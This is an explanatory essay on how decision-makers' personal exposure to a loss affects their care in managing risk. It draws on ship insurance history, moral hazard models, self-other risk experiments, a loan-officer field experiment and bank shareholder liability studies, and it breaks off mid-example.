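# Does decision-makers' personal exposure to a risk change how carefully they manage it?

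## What does it mean to be exposed to a risk, and why might it change behaviour?

People who manage a risk differ in how much of the harm could fall on them. United States Army parachute riggers pack parachutes for other soldiers, and every trainee has to jump with one that he or she packed. British shipowners of the 1860s could stay ashore, and a few of them made more money from a wreck than from a safe voyage. In a speech to Parliament in the 1870s, recorded in Hansard, the MP Thomas Brassey described one such ship, the *Sir William Eyre*, whose owner valued her at £8,000 and collected £18,000 from insurers after her loss. Sailors on a ship like that could drown, and the law barred them from insuring their wages, on the grounds that a sailor sure of his pay might try less hard to finish the voyage.

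Scholars of law and economics have long asked whether people take more care when a loss would fall on them. The answer matters for banks, factories, hospitals, armies and, more recently, the companies that build the most capable AI systems. *Personal exposure* is the share of a possible loss that would fall on the decision-maker, whether in body, money, liberty, reputation or family. *Insulation* is any arrangement or circumstance that keeps the loss away from that person. *Care* is burdensome effort or restraint that lowers the probability or size of a harm.

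### Kinds of exposure

Riggers face legal as well as physical risk. Sergeant Jerica Ogle, a rigger, told Bernard in *Warriors. Paratroopers. Riggers* that if an investigation traces a failed parachute to the rigger, the case counts as attempted murder: "You will go to jail." This is her account rather than the text of a statute. Inspectors also clear each stage of the packing. So even if riggers had a spotless safety record, it would be unclear how much of it was due to the physical risk of jumping, the threat of jail or the inspections.

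The shipowner's exposure is financial, or would have been without the insurance. Reputational exposure is harder to identify, but the same trade offers a possible case. In the early 1870s the MP Samuel Plimsoll ran a loud public campaign against owners of unseaworthy ships. Deaths among British merchant seamen then fell from 9,181 in one three-year period to 7,612 in the next. According to Hansard, Joseph Chamberlain, the minister responsible for shipping, gave these figures to the Commons in 1884 and attributed the fall less to new legislation than to public attention and the owners' self-examination. Over the following three years deaths rose to 9,553. This is consistent with a scare that wore off, though bad weather could also have produced the pattern. *Samuel Plimsoll and the 1880 Carriage of Grain Legislation* (Glover, 2020) shows that Plimsoll was often careless with facts, which suggests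 that reputational exposure depends on who is accused, so a careful owner may suffer along with a reckless one.

Family exposure covers losses to people close to the decider. A legislator voting on a war with a son of military age has it.

These kinds of exposure differ in how easily a person can transfer them. An insurer will take over a financial loss for a fee, but nobody sells a policy that transfers a prison term or an injury to someone else. Bodily exposure has a ceiling, however, because a captain can lose no more than their own life, whether the wreck kills ten passengers or a thousand.

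### Moral hazard

Moral hazard is the tendency to take more risk, or less care, when someone else bears the loss. The idea comes from insurance, and economic discussions of it usually start with Kenneth Arrow's 1963 article, *Uncertainty and the Welfare Economics of Medical Care*. Arrow wrote that insurance works best when the insured event is outside the insured person's control, but that in practice it never completely is. A householder can't rule out a fire, but carelessness makes one more likely, and arson is the extreme case. Medical insurance has a related problem, because the bill depends on the patient's choice of doctor and on how freely the doctor prescribes.

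In a lecture summarised by Econlib, the economist Amy Finkelstein distinguishes between people taking worse care of themselves because they have insurance and people using more medical care once the insurer is paying. Health economists mostly study the extra spending. The relevant effect for safety is the first, in which people take less care before a loss occurs.

Arrow thought the case for insurance was "overwhelming" despite moral hazard, because insurance spares people from ruin. But the same protection also weakens their motive to be careful, and *Moral hazard and observability* (Holmström, 1979) explains why. If an insurer could watch everything a customer did, it could write the precautions into the contract and cover the whole loss. Because it can't, it has to leave some of the loss with the customer as a motive to take care. *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (Holmström, 2016) illustrates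 this with burglary insurance. If good locks make a break-in less likely but don't affect how much a burglar takes, the customer should pay a fixed sum for each break-in (a deductible) and the insurer should pay everything above it, because the amount stolen adds no evidence about the locks beyond the break-in itself.

Victorian ship insurance often left the owner with nothing at stake. A Royal Commission on unseaworthy ships concluded that insurance tended to make owners "less careful in the management of their ships". An over-insured owner could even gain from a loss. Hansard records one MP's argument that an owner who insures a £20,000 ship for £30,000 has in effect bet £10,000 that she will sink. Lord Eslington, who had sat on the commission, answered that over-valuation was a small exception to the general rule, and Brassey himself called the *Sir William Eyre* an extreme case. A parliamentary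 committee had identified the problem in 1836; according to Glover, legislation followed in 1906.

### A model of care

Economists usually describe the choice with a small model. A decider picks an amount *x* to spend on care, counting time and lost business as well as money. The chance of harm, *p(x)*, falls as *x* rises. If the harm happens it costs *H* in total, and the decider bears a share *s* of that. The decider then chooses the *x* that makes

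*x + s · p(x) · H*

as small as possible. When *s* is 1, the decider faces the whole cost, and the choice that suits the decider also suits everyone else.

In this example, the harm would be a loss of 100 million. Its chance of happening is 10% if the decision-maker spends nothing on care, 4% if they spend 1 million, and 1% if they spend 3 million. The last three columns give the cost of care plus the average loss, in millions.

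| Spending on care | Chance of harm | Cost to everyone | Cost to a decider who bears 20% | Cost to a decider who bears 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10 | 2 | **0.5** |
| 1 | 4% | 5 | **1.8** | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1% | **4** | 3.2 | 3.05 |

Society does best with the most care. A decider who bears 20% of the loss picks the middle level, where spending 1 million and facing a 4% chance of losing 20 million gives an expected cost of 1.8 million. A decider who bears 5% spends nothing. Compared with the safest option, spending nothing saves that decider 2.55 million on average but leaves society as a whole 6 million worse off.

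In this example, greater exposure changes the decider's behaviour only when it crosses a threshold. The middle level of precaution becomes better for the decider than doing nothing once their share passes one sixth, and the top level becomes best only above two thirds. Raising the share from 15% to 20% would therefore cut the chance of harm from 10% to 4%, while raising it from 20% to 60% would change nothing. Real precautions can often be adjusted more gradually, but some are all-or-nothing, so a study that finds no effect may simply have compared levels of exposure that fall between the same two thresholds.

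The share can also fall below zero, as it did for the over-insured shipowner, who had no selfish reason to spend anything on care.

### Deciders who cannot pay

A law that makes the decider pay for all the harm ought to set *s* at 1. It doesn't if the decider can't pay. Suppose the decider owes the full 100 million in law but has assets of only 20 million. The worst that can happen is the loss of the 20 million, so the three options cost 2, 1.8 and 3.2 million, exactly as they did for the decider who bore 20%, and the choice is again the middle level. (If care costs cash, paying for it also shrinks what is left to lose. The middle level still wins.)

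A person or company with too few assets to pay for the harm it may cause has less to fear from a lawsuit. This is called the judgment-proof problem, and Shavell (1986) worked out the theory in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. Somebody with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000. In a larger example, an electric utility with $100 million in assets is considering a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars in damage. The utility may build the plant when it shouldn't, and then spend too little on running it safely.

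The gap grows with the size of the possible harm. If the harm in the worked example rises to 1 billion, the three options cost everyone 100, 41 and 13 million, which makes the case for the most care far stronger. The private costs to the decider with 20 million stay the same.

The legal rule makes some difference. Under strict liability, whoever causes harm pays for it, however careful they were. Under negligence, they pay only if they fell short of reasonable care. Shavell argued that the judgment-proof problem is milder under negligence, because a decider who meets the standard escapes liability instead of just making it less likely. If courts treat 3 million as reasonable care in the example, a decider will spend that much with assets above 50 million under negligence, but needs about 67 million under strict liability. This ranking isn't secure, because MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment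 Proof Problem*, gets the opposite result by treating care as a monetary expense, where Shavell treated it as effort.

Shavell's model supports compulsory insurance only if the insurer can check the policyholder's precautions and set the premium accordingly. If the insurer can't, insurance makes matters worse, because the policyholder no longer risks losing even the 20 million. Shavell's last resort is criminal punishment, especially prison, for people whom losing their assets would not deter, though such punishment is costly for society.

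### Why exposed people may still be careless

The decision-maker in the model knows the true chance of harm, but real decision-makers may not. Someone who would bear the entire 100 million loss but thinks its chance is 0.5%, when it is really 10%, expects an average loss of half a million and spends nothing, just like the person who bears 5%. Drivers seem to make a similar mistake. Jin (2020), an economist at the University of Toronto, found that drivers' phone use was risky but did not respond to changes in their insurance cover or to weather that made it riskier. A single text-message warning reduced phone use by 15%, and the effect lasted. If drivers weren't thinking about the danger, their share of the loss could hardly have affected their phone use.

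Dangerous jobs also tend to draw people who mind danger less. Army parachute riggers, for example, must qualify as military parachutists before their training starts, so the Army can't observe how someone terrified of jumping would pack a parachute.

How carefully decision-makers manage a risk also depends on what they gain by taking it. Chamberlain told the Commons about an 1884 committee report, which found that many of the most important steamship lines almost invariably ran through fog in the open ocean faster than the law allowed. The captains were on board and so exposed to the danger themselves, but a fast passage was presumably worth more to them, or to the employers who judged them, than the added chance of a collision. In the formula, such a gain works like an extra cost of care.

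Too much exposure can make people over-cautious. In the example, a fourth option might be to spend 4 million and cut the chance of harm to 0.5%. The total cost to everyone would be 4.5 million, compared with 4 million if spending stopped at 3 million. But a decision-maker who would face prison or the end of a career after an accident might feel it as a loss of 300 million. That person would choose the extra spending, because their total would be 5.5 million instead of 6 million. Doctors who order tests mainly to protect themselves are often suspected of this kind of over-caution. If people are already over-cautious, raising their exposure makes things worse.

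People respond to whatever the penalty or reward is attached to. A plant manager who loses pay for every reported injury can protect that pay by preventing injuries or by discouraging people from reporting them. Holmström, who spent decades working on the theory of incentives, came to think that strong financial incentives inside firms are often "very dysfunctional". He cites the managers at the bank Wells Fargo who sold phony accounts to raise their bonuses.

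### Why simple comparisons mislead

The obvious test is to compare how many accidents exposed and insulated people have. J. W. Barclay, an MP with some experience of underwriting, tried this in the debate on ship insurance. Three firms in Aberdeen left their 38 ships practically uninsured, and over ten years they lost no more than a third or a quarter of what they would have paid in premiums. Barclay inferred from this and similar cases that more than three quarters of the casualties insurers paid for were avoidable.

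The inference is shaky because careful management may have led to the lack of insurance, and not the other way round. Premiums have to cover an insurer's expenses as well as its claims, so a firm with sound ships and good crews has the least reason to buy a policy priced for the average owner. Barclay also mentioned a firm trading in the East that carried only partial insurance and had few losses, while three steamers it had sold soon had serious accidents under new owners. This example is better evidence in that it compares the same ships under different owners, but a firm is likely to sell its poorer ships, which might have had accidents even if it had kept them.

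In other markets the bias runs the opposite way. Finkelstein and McGarry, in *Private Information and its Effect on Market Equilibrium*, studied American long-term care insurance. They identified more cautious people by their use of preventive medicine, such as flu shots. These people were more likely to buy the insurance and less likely to enter a nursing home, so simply comparing insured and uninsured people would hide any effect of the insurance on behaviour. Cutler, Finkelstein and McGarry, in *Preference Heterogeneity and Insurance Markets*, found that across five kinds of insurance, people who took more risks were less likely to hold a policy.

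Researchers want a *natural experiment*, a change in law or circumstance that exposes some people to a risk but not others who are otherwise similar. Something close to one arose in Israel, where many employers gave staff car insurance as a benefit, so the employer, not the driver, determined how much an accident would cost the driver. Weisburd (2015), in *Identifying moral hazard in car insurance contracts*, used an insurer's records from 2001 to 2008 to isolate the effect of that cost on accidents. The benefit reduced the driver's cost by $235 per accident on average, and each $100 reduction raised the probability of an accident by 1.7 percentage points, about a tenth of the average rate of 16.3%. This is a sizeable effect for a small sum, even though the drivers still risked injury. Other estimates are smaller. *On the Road Again*, which covers American states from 1982 to 2006, estimates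 that traffic deaths rose by about 0.1% for each 1% rise in the minimum insurance a state required.

Evidence from employers' benefits is still open to the objection that people who get a company car may have longer commutes or harder schedules, and crash more for that reason. Weisburd addressed this in separate work on a law that doubled the monthly tax rate on company cars, using *difference-in-differences*. The method compares the change over time in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one. If accidents per hundred drivers fall from 16 to 13 in the affected group and from 15 to 14 in the other, the estimated effect is a reduction of 3 minus 1, or 2 accidents per hundred drivers. Longer commutes don't bias this estimate if they were equally long before and after the change. Anything else that affected only one group at the same time could still bias it, so researchers check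 whether the two groups followed parallel trends in the years before the change.

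## Do people gamble more when someone else bears the loss?

Researchers in a laboratory can decide at random who bears the outcome of a choice, so they don't need a change in the law to separate exposed people from insulated ones. The usual experiment offers a choice such as £5 for certain or a 20% chance of £25. Both options are worth £5 on average, so the choice depends on how a person feels about risk. Participants choose for themselves and then for someone else, often a stranger who has no say, though some researchers use two separate groups instead. Other versions involve possible losses, or replace the money with a medical treatment or a decision about a relationship. If insulation alone made people reckless, they would gamble more often for others than for themselves.

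### The pooled experiments

In the meta-analysis *Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others?*, Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019) found almost no difference, on average, between the risks people took for themselves and for others. They averaged 78 results from 49 studies with 7,576 participants. To put different tasks on one scale, they divided the gap between choices for oneself and choices for others by the typical spread of individual choices. The average gap was 0.009 on this scale, where 0.2 is conventionally considered small.

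That average combines effects in opposite directions. In choices about relationships, such as whether to ask a friend on a date, people took more risk for others than for themselves, by 0.57. In medical choices they took less, by 0.30. Money choices, which made up 54 of the 78 results, showed no overall difference, but people gambled less for others when every option meant losing money (0.26) and slightly more when every option meant winning some or none (0.16, on the border of statistical significance). There was no difference when the gamble could either win or lose money, as most investments can.

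Two other meta-analyses reached different averages. One, by Pavel Atanasov, covers 28 results from 18 studies with 4,784 participants. The economics blog Marginal Revolution reproduced its abstract in *We are more risk-averse for other people*. The other is Polman and Wu's *Decision making for others involving risk* (2020), whose estimates appear in Mayiwar (2025), *(Almost) No Evidence of Self–Other Differences in Risk Preferences and Cognitive Processing*.

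| Meta-analysis | Average difference | Larger differences |
|---|---|---|
| Atanasov, via Marginal Revolution | 0.15 towards caution for others | 0.33 towards caution where losses were possible |
| Batteux and colleagues | None | 0.57 towards risk in relationships, 0.30 towards caution in medicine |
| Polman and Wu, via Mayiwar | 0.10 towards risk for others | 0.66 to 0.78 towards caution in some high-stakes hypothetical scenarios |

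Polman and Wu's average barely conflicts with that of Batteux and colleagues, whose margin of error runs up to 0.11. Atanasov's is harder to reconcile. The share of choices with a possible loss can't explain the gap, since these made up half of Atanasov's results and about 60% of those in the 2019 analysis. A likelier reason is that the analyses included different studies. Batteux and colleagues describe an earlier meta-analysis, apparently Atanasov's, that included nothing from after 2011 and found that people were more cautious for others only in medical choices. Economists have since run many more experiments with money, where the difference between choosing for oneself and for others is close to zero. An average over all studies therefore mostly reflects which kinds of choices researchers studied, and none of the three averages supports a general tendency to gamble more with other people's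 outcomes.

### Why people protect others

Choices about physical safety are closest to the work of managing a danger, and in these people protected others more than themselves. In *I can take the risk, but you should be safe*, Stone, Choi and colleagues (2013) presented 270 psychology students with eight everyday dangers and four romantic dilemmas. About half the students who chose for themselves would stay in an aeroplane seat next to a passenger with flu, but only 16% of those who chose for a friend would leave the friend there. Across all eight dangers, students took the risky option 30.5% of the time for themselves and 18.0% for a friend. In the romantic dilemmas, they took it more often for a friend (77.2%) than for themselves (54.9%). A second experiment, on bird flu, a radioactive bomb and hand-washing, again found more caution for a friend.

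Stone and colleagues explain both results with social values theory, which Stone and Allgaier had proposed in 2008. It holds that people who decide for someone else mostly follow what their social group approves of, whereas people who decide for themselves also weigh things like inconvenience. Students approve of caution about flu and of boldness in dating. The theory also predicts a wider gap between decisions for oneself and for others where approval is stronger, and the results from the twelve scenarios roughly fit this. But the researchers had picked the eight dangers because other students approved of caution in them, so the experiment can't show how common such dangers are. They note that people may value courage in soldiers and firefighters. By the same logic, someone in a workplace that admires boldness might take more risk on behalf of others.

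Another explanation, suggested by Atanasov, is that people who choose for others care more about avoiding blame for a loss than about earning credit for a gain. The evidence is mixed. *Self-Other Differences in Decision-Making under Risk* (2018) reports two studies in which people preferred sure gains more strongly when they chose for others than for themselves, as the researchers expected. But choosing for others made no difference to their preferences over losses, where blame should matter most.

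A third idea is that people feel less hope and fear about outcomes that affect someone else. Most people avoid gambles over gains and accept gambles over losses, and weaker emotions should weaken both tendencies. The money results in the 2019 meta-analysis fit this fairly well. The safety and dating results don't, because weaker fear for a friend might explain boldness in dating but not extra caution about flu. The findings on gains are also fragile. In *The impact of information presentation on self-other risk decision-making*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) found that participants were more cautious for others when they learned the odds by experience, but not when the odds were also described to them.

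### Small stakes and students

Most of these experiments involved small sums. Batteux and colleagues note that studies with real payments tended to pay out single-digit amounts, and that all but one of the money studies used sums of two or three digits. Someone who is careless with a stranger's £5 might still be very careful with a stranger's savings.

The same researchers tested this with larger sums in *Do we become more cautious for others when large amounts of money...* Their first experiment included imaginary sums of up to £1 million, and their second used sums of up to £50, with a real bonus of at most £15. When they pooled the two experiments, people took more risk for others over the larger sums (by 0.27) and showed no difference over the smaller ones. If responsibility made people careful, we would expect the opposite. The extra risk appeared in choices about possible winnings but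 not in choices about losses. Eriksen, Kvaløy and Luzuriaga (2020), in *Risk taking on behalf of others*, found a slight tendency to take less risk with other people's money, so the result isn't settled.

Students also have little practice in deciding for others. Mayiwar ran four experiments with 1,337 Norwegians, including financial advisers, who chose between pension investments, and managers in a municipality and a hospital, who faced a choice about layoffs. Participants decided either for themselves or for a client or colleague, and this made no consistent difference. The one exception was that the financial advisers picked the risky pension less often for a client than for themselves, but this difference appeared only when Mayiwar counted which option they chose rather than how strongly they preferred it. The experiments were big enough to detect the large effects that Polman and Wu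 found for similar scenarios, but they could easily have missed an average difference of 0.10.

The professionals' choices were still hypothetical. Even in experiments with real payments, no participant ends up poorer. In the £50 experiment, for example, a participant whose bonus came out negative got no bonus. Losing part of a windfall may feel different from losing a house, and no ethics committee would let researchers expose a participant to injury or prison.

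### Answering to the person affected

Outside the laboratory, people who decide for others usually have to answer for the result, so their reputations are at some risk. Batteux and colleagues describe an experiment by Pollmann, Potters and Trautmann in which people took more risk when they invested for someone else than for themselves. The difference disappeared when the investors were accountable for their choices.

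Accountability doesn't always make people more cautious, though. *Third-party decision-making under risk as a function of prior gains and losses* (Losecaat Vermeer, Boksem and Sanfey, 2020) reviews studies with conflicting results, including one in which people took more risk when they had to justify their choices in front of the person affected. In the paper's own experiment, 115 students won or lost €1.20 on a timing task and could then take an even bet that would roughly double or cancel the result. Some played for themselves. Others played for another participant, who would rate either the payout alone or both the payout and the choices that led to it. A good rating earned the player €1.

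People bet more often after a loss than after a win. This difference was smaller when they played for someone else, particularly when that person would rate only the payout. Fuller accountability therefore seems to have made people treat the other person's money more like their own, which included a stronger urge to gamble after a loss.

### Profiting from someone else's risk

Choosing for another person differs from profiting from that person's risk. Suppose an adviser can put a client's money on an even bet that either gains 100 or loses 120, for an average loss of 10. An adviser on a fixed fee has no selfish reason to take the bet or refuse it. An adviser who keeps 20% of any gain and bears none of the loss makes 10 on average by taking it. If that adviser also bore 20% of any loss, they would lose 2 on average.

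The experiments described so far mostly resemble the fixed fee, because they protect the decider from the loss but also remove the gain. The safety scenarios remove the burden of taking care too. A student who moves a friend away from a passenger with flu doesn't have to stand in the aisle and wait for another seat. The Victorian shipowner, by contrast, paid for repairs and kept the profits of the voyage, while the crew risked drowning. Moral hazard depends on that combination, so a finding that people are careful on behalf of friends is weak evidence of how shipowners behaved.

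Cole, Kanz and Klapper (2015), in *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, varied the decider's own stake. They recruited 206 loan officers from Indian banks, typically with ten years' experience, and had them judge real applications for small business loans. A lender had already processed these applications, so the researchers knew which loans had gone bad and could pay the officers accordingly. In each session an officer judged six applications under a randomly assigned pay scheme:

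- The baseline scheme paid 20 rupees for approving a loan that was repaid, nothing for approving one that defaulted, and 10 rupees for turning an application down.
- The volume scheme paid a bonus for every approval, whether or not the borrower repaid.
- The penalty scheme paid more for good loans and took money away for bad ones.

Average earnings were about one and a half times a typical officer's hourly wage, a much stronger incentive than most laboratory studies offer.

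Officers approved 71% of applications under the baseline scheme. Paying them by volume raised that by about 8 percentage points and lowered the profit per loan. The penalty scheme made officers 11 points less likely to approve a bad loan, while their overall approvals fell by less than 4 points, so they became better at telling good loans from bad rather than only refusing more loans. When they had to pay to see parts of an applicant's file, they bought about one extra section. Profit per loan rose by roughly 3% of a typical loan. The penalty scheme changed both the reward and the penalty, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the fear of losing money.

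Officers paid for volume also gave applications higher credit ratings, by up to 0.16 on the standardised scale, even though the ratings had no effect on their pay and the researchers had told them that no one would review the ratings. Cole and colleagues suggest that these officers may find fewer problems because they look less hard, may not want to approve a loan they have just rated badly, or may talk themselves into believing that the loan is sound. A bank that pays for volume may therefore make riskier loans and give them better ratings.

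The officers were motivated by more than money. Under volume pay, an officer who cared only about the bonus would have approved every loan without reading the application, and most officers approved far fewer. The borrowers and the lender had nothing at stake in the experiment, so this restraint probably came from professional habit or concern for reputation. In a study that Cole and colleagues cite, Agarwal and Ben-David found a similar response to pay in real lending. When an American bank began to reward loan volume, its staff took more risk and its loans performed worse.

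Delaying pay weakened the incentive considerably. Compared with officers on the baseline scheme, those on the penalty scheme bought 1.2 more sections of a file if they would be paid immediately, but about half a section fewer if they would be paid three months later. Many harms that people manage at work take much longer than three months to appear.

The experiment's most direct test of personal exposure gave the weakest result. An officer's pay for a session could not normally fall below zero, however bad the loans. The researchers therefore gave some officers 200 rupees at the start, enough to cover the largest possible penalty, and let them keep whatever they didn't lose. These officers put more effort into checking applications, but the differences in effort and caution were small and not statistically significant. The researchers state in the paper's abstract that this floor on losses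 was one of the things that muted the effect of pay, which is more confident than these estimates justify. Only 163 sessions included the 200 rupees, so the test could have missed a modest effect. The sum was also worth less than two hours' wages, whereas a loan officer who approves bad loans at a real bank can lose their job.

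## Did bankers with less to lose run riskier banks?

The men who ran New England's banks in the 1870s owned large blocks of their banks' shares, and those shares carried *double liability*. When a bank failed, its shareholders lost their investment and could owe up to the same amount again to repay depositors, so a president who had put in $10,000 could lose $20,000.

*For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) compares bank presidents who faced this risk in full with others whom a change in marriage law had partly protected from it. The protected presidents ran their banks with more borrowed money, made more risky and fraudulent loans, and were slower to admit losses. Their banks also lost more in the depression that followed the financial panic of 1873. The detailed estimates are in the researchers' 2018 working paper of the same main title.

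### What a wedding date could protect

Under traditional American law, a husband took ownership of his wife's money and other movable property, and his creditors could seize it. Between 1844 and 1862, each of the six New England states passed a law that protected a wife's property from her husband's creditors. The laws covered only couples who married afterwards, because the US Constitution forbids states to impair existing contracts. They also excluded anything a husband had transferred to his wife, so a banker couldn't protect his savings by giving them to her.

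In an example from a VoxEU column, a banker with $100 marries a woman with $100 and invests $75 in his bank, which fails. If they married under the old law, the regulator can demand another $75 from the household, leaving it with $50. If they married under the new law, the regulator can take only the banker's remaining $25, and the household keeps the wife's $100.

Using marriage records and the census, Koudijs and colleagues traced 546 of the 687 presidents of New England's national banks (those under federal regulation) between 1867 and 1873. About a quarter had married under the new laws. These men were on average almost ten years younger than the rest, and younger bankers may be bolder for other reasons. The researchers adjusted for each president's age, age at first marriage, and the county and year in which he ran his bank. The remaining differences between the groups were largely beyond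 the men's control: how early a state had passed its law, and whether a first wife had died. Of the insulated presidents, 45% had remarried, compared with 11% of the others.

Results from this period are also easier to interpret because there was no deposit insurance and the banks were too small for anyone to expect a government rescue, so neither could make a president less afraid of failure.

### Before and after the panic

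Koudijs and colleagues found moderate differences between the two groups of banks:

| Measure | Average bank | Difference with an insulated president |
|---|---|---|
| Loans and securities per $100 of capital, 1867–73 | $134 | $9.60 more |
| Loans above the legal limit for one borrower | 6% of loans | 4.1 points more |
| Loans secured on property, which the law restricted | 4% of loans | 3.3 points more |
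| Total profit since 1873, as a share of 1873 capital | 26% by 1878 | About 5 points less by 1877 |
| Change in deposits since 1873 | Almost none by 1878 | An extra fall of 13% by 1877 |

Capital is the owners' money in the bank. The more a bank lends per dollar of capital, the smaller the loss that can wipe the owners out. An extra $9.60 would move a bank from the middle of the range to about a third of the way down from the top. The average bank stayed profitable through the depression, so the "extra losses" of insulated presidents mostly meant lower profits. Some of the estimates for 1878 are only borderline significant.

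The illegal loans and the treatment of bad debts are better evidence of how carefully presidents managed risk. Insulated presidents had about the same share of overdue loans as exposed ones, but they wrote fewer of them off. A write-off usually forced a bank to cut its dividend. A president could avoid that by rolling the loan over, at the risk of a larger loss later. Higher borrowing before the panic explains only about 6% to 13% of the later gap in performance, leaving most of it to be explained by the choice of loans and the response to the crisis.

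The fall in deposits is harder to interpret, because depositors had good reason to leave a bank whose president could shelter his household's money, even if he ran the bank well.

If the marriage laws caused the extra risk, they should have mattered most to men with rich wives. Koudijs and colleagues estimated each family's wealth from the 1850 census, using the average property of families with the same surname and state of birth. Borrowing and losses rose most where the wife's family was rich relative to the husband's. This makes it harder to attribute the extra risk to a general difference between men who married early and late. The average effect may understate how much exposure matters, because by the researchers' calculation a failure would have reached the wife's property in only about half of cases.

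Riskier banks might also have picked insulated presidents. When a bank changed its president, one with unusually high borrowing was 6.6 percentage points more likely to appoint an insulated man, compared with an average of 32%. Koudijs and colleagues treat this difference as small, and it isn't statistically significant, but it is a fifth of the average. Comparing the same bank under different presidents avoids much of this problem. In that comparison, lending was $4.50 higher per $100 of capital under insulated presidents, which is about half the main estimate and only borderline significant. The researchers found no sign that future bankers had timed their weddings to benefit from the laws, and adjusting for family wealth did not change the estimate for borrowing.

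### Elijah Drew's bank

Elijah Drew founded the Eleventh Ward Bank in Boston in 1872 and owned about $45,000 of its shares. He had married his second wife, Hannah Haynes, in 1855, under the new Massachusetts law. In 1873 she inherited $250,000 from her father. Most of Drew's own money was in a heavily mortgaged apartment building.

A federal examiner inspected the bank and complained repeatedly about creative bookkeeping and low cash reserves. He suspected that a large loan to H. M. Bearce, which exceeded the legal limit, was not the safe commercial debt Drew claimed. The loan turned out to be tied to speculative property investments in Houston. The examiner also advised against paying a dividend because so many loans looked doubtful, but Drew ignored him.

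Bearce defaulted in January 1877, depositors rushed to withdraw their money, and the examiner eventually put the bank into liquidation. Regulators claimed $140,000 from Drew, partly under double liability and partly because he had personally guaranteed many of the bank's loans. They recovered nothing; his building was worth $266,000 and carried debts of $380,000. Hannah Drew had promised to support the bank "to save Drew's good name", but she backed out once the size of the losses became clear.

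Drew was legally liable for a large sum but had almost nothing creditors could collect. Under the old marriage law, his wife's inheritance could have covered the whole claim.

Other presidents took similar risks and did well. Edwin McNeil, who had also married under a new law, lent most of his Connecticut bank's money to a local railroad, against the rules. The railroad performed well through the depression, and McNeil kept collecting high dividends.

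Exposed presidents may have been so cautious that they turned away good but risky borrowers. Koudijs and colleagues looked for signs of this in the 1870 records of 912 manufacturing firms, using steam engines as an example of a new technology that needed a large loan. Firms in counties with more bank capital were more likely to use steam, but the share of that capital controlled by insulated presidents made no difference. The researchers call this evidence suggestive. It covers one technology, and a comparison of counties could miss the effect of individual bankers. In an interview for *Should Bankers Be Forced to Put Some Skin in the Game?* (Waikar, 2018), Koudijs called finding the right amount of liability "a tricky problem".

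### Single and double liability in the Depression

Double liability lasted until the 1930s, but some states had *single liability*, or ordinary limited liability, for state-regulated banks, so shareholders could lose only their investment. In *Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure*, Aldunate, Jenter and colleagues (2021) compared about 4,200 state-regulated banks during the Great Depression. They matched states with single liability to neighbours with double liability, such as Connecticut with Massachusetts and Alabama with Georgia, and kept only banks of similar size.

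Between 1929 and February 1933, single-liability banks were 8.4 percentage points, or 29%, more likely than double-liability banks to close, sell out to another bank or have to raise emergency capital. The gap appeared in all eight pairs of areas. To allow for local shocks, the researchers also compared national banks, which had double liability everywhere, across the same borders. This made the estimate larger but less precise, and the result fell just short of conventional statistical significance.

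When regulators make banks safer by requiring more capital, it is hard to tell whether the banks survive because their owners are more careful or because the banks can absorb larger losses. Double liability avoids this problem because shareholders made the extra payment only after the bank had failed, when the money could no longer keep it open.

Double liability could still have made depositors less careful, however. They would recover more from a failed double-liability bank, so they had less reason to watch it closely or withdraw their money at the first bad news. Anderson, Barth and Choi (2018), in *Reducing Moral Hazard at the Expense of Market Discipline*, argue that this may have cancelled out the gain in shareholders' caution. They compared state banks in New York, which had double liability, with those in New Jersey, which had single liability, again using national banks to allow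 for local conditions. They found no significant difference in how much cash or capital the banks held before the Depression. During the Depression, deposits at single-liability banks shrank by an extra 2.75 percentage points every six months.

Their results conflict less with those of Aldunate and colleagues than they seem to. Aldunate and colleagues also found no difference in borrowing or cash before the Depression, and they suspect that the extra risk was in the quality of the loans, or in gambles that banks took after their first losses. Balance sheets from the period aren't detailed enough to show either. The two groups disagree mainly about why depositors withdrew their money. Anderson and colleagues attribute the withdrawals to depositors' weaker protection, while Aldunate and colleagues attribute them to the banks' worse condition. Both may be right. A run can ruin even a carefully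 managed bank, so the 29% gap may include some failures that had little to do with carelessness.

Earlier studies, as Aldunate and colleagues and Koudijs and colleagues summarise them, also conflict. Esty (1998) studied 84 banks and found that those with single liability held riskier assets. Mitchener and Richardson (2013) found that banks in single-liability states borrowed more. Grossman (2001) found that those states had more bank failures in normal times but fewer during banking crises, including 1930. The crisis result is the opposite of what Aldunate and colleagues found for the Depression. But Grossman compared state totals, so differences in bank size or local conditions could have distorted the comparison. The evidence from individual banks in matched areas deserves more weight.

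These studies concern shareholders, who were not always the people making decisions. Aldunate (2021), summarising the research, suggests that double liability worked mainly through managers and directors, who typically owned many shares themselves. The New England study supports this, because the marriage laws there changed how much a bank's president could personally lose. Aldunate's suggestion would also help explain why the rule was unpopular. During the Depression, many shareholders who had played no part in running a bank received demands for money when they could least afford to pay, and legislators soon replaced double liability with deposit insurance.

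### Why shares did not make bankers careful in 2008

Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2011) found that banks whose chief executives owned the most shares did no better in the 2008 crisis than other banks, though they should have if owning shares makes bankers careful. Koudijs and colleagues, citing this study and a later one, say such banks performed worse and tended to fail more.

Part of the explanation is that some chief executives had already taken money out of their banks. Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010) studied pay at Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, two investment banks that collapsed in 2008. According to VoxEU's account of the study, Lehman's chief executive, Dick Fuld, owned about $200 million of the bank's stock in 2000, which later became worthless. Between 2000 and 2008 he took out about $520 million in cash bonuses and share sales, none of which Lehman's creditors could take. In 2009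 he sold a Florida house worth $13.5 million to his wife for $100, a kind of transfer that New England's marriage laws had not protected.

Cashing out early explains how chief executives could remain well off after their banks collapsed, but not why banks might do worse when their chief executives held more shares. One possible reason is that a share in a heavily indebted company exposes its owner to gains much more than to losses.

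In an example from Becht, Bolton and Roell's *Bank Governance* (2026), a bank has assets of $30 and owes $30, so its shares are worth nothing. It can put $10 of its assets into a project that has a 10% chance of returning $80 and a 90% chance of returning nothing, which is an average loss of $2. If the project succeeds, the bank has $100, and $70 is left for shareholders after it pays its debts. If the project fails, the bank has $20 and the creditors lose $10, but the shareholders lose nothing because their shares were already worthless.

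Double liability would change their choice. Suppose that the shareholders had originally invested $10 and so could owe another $10 if the bank failed:

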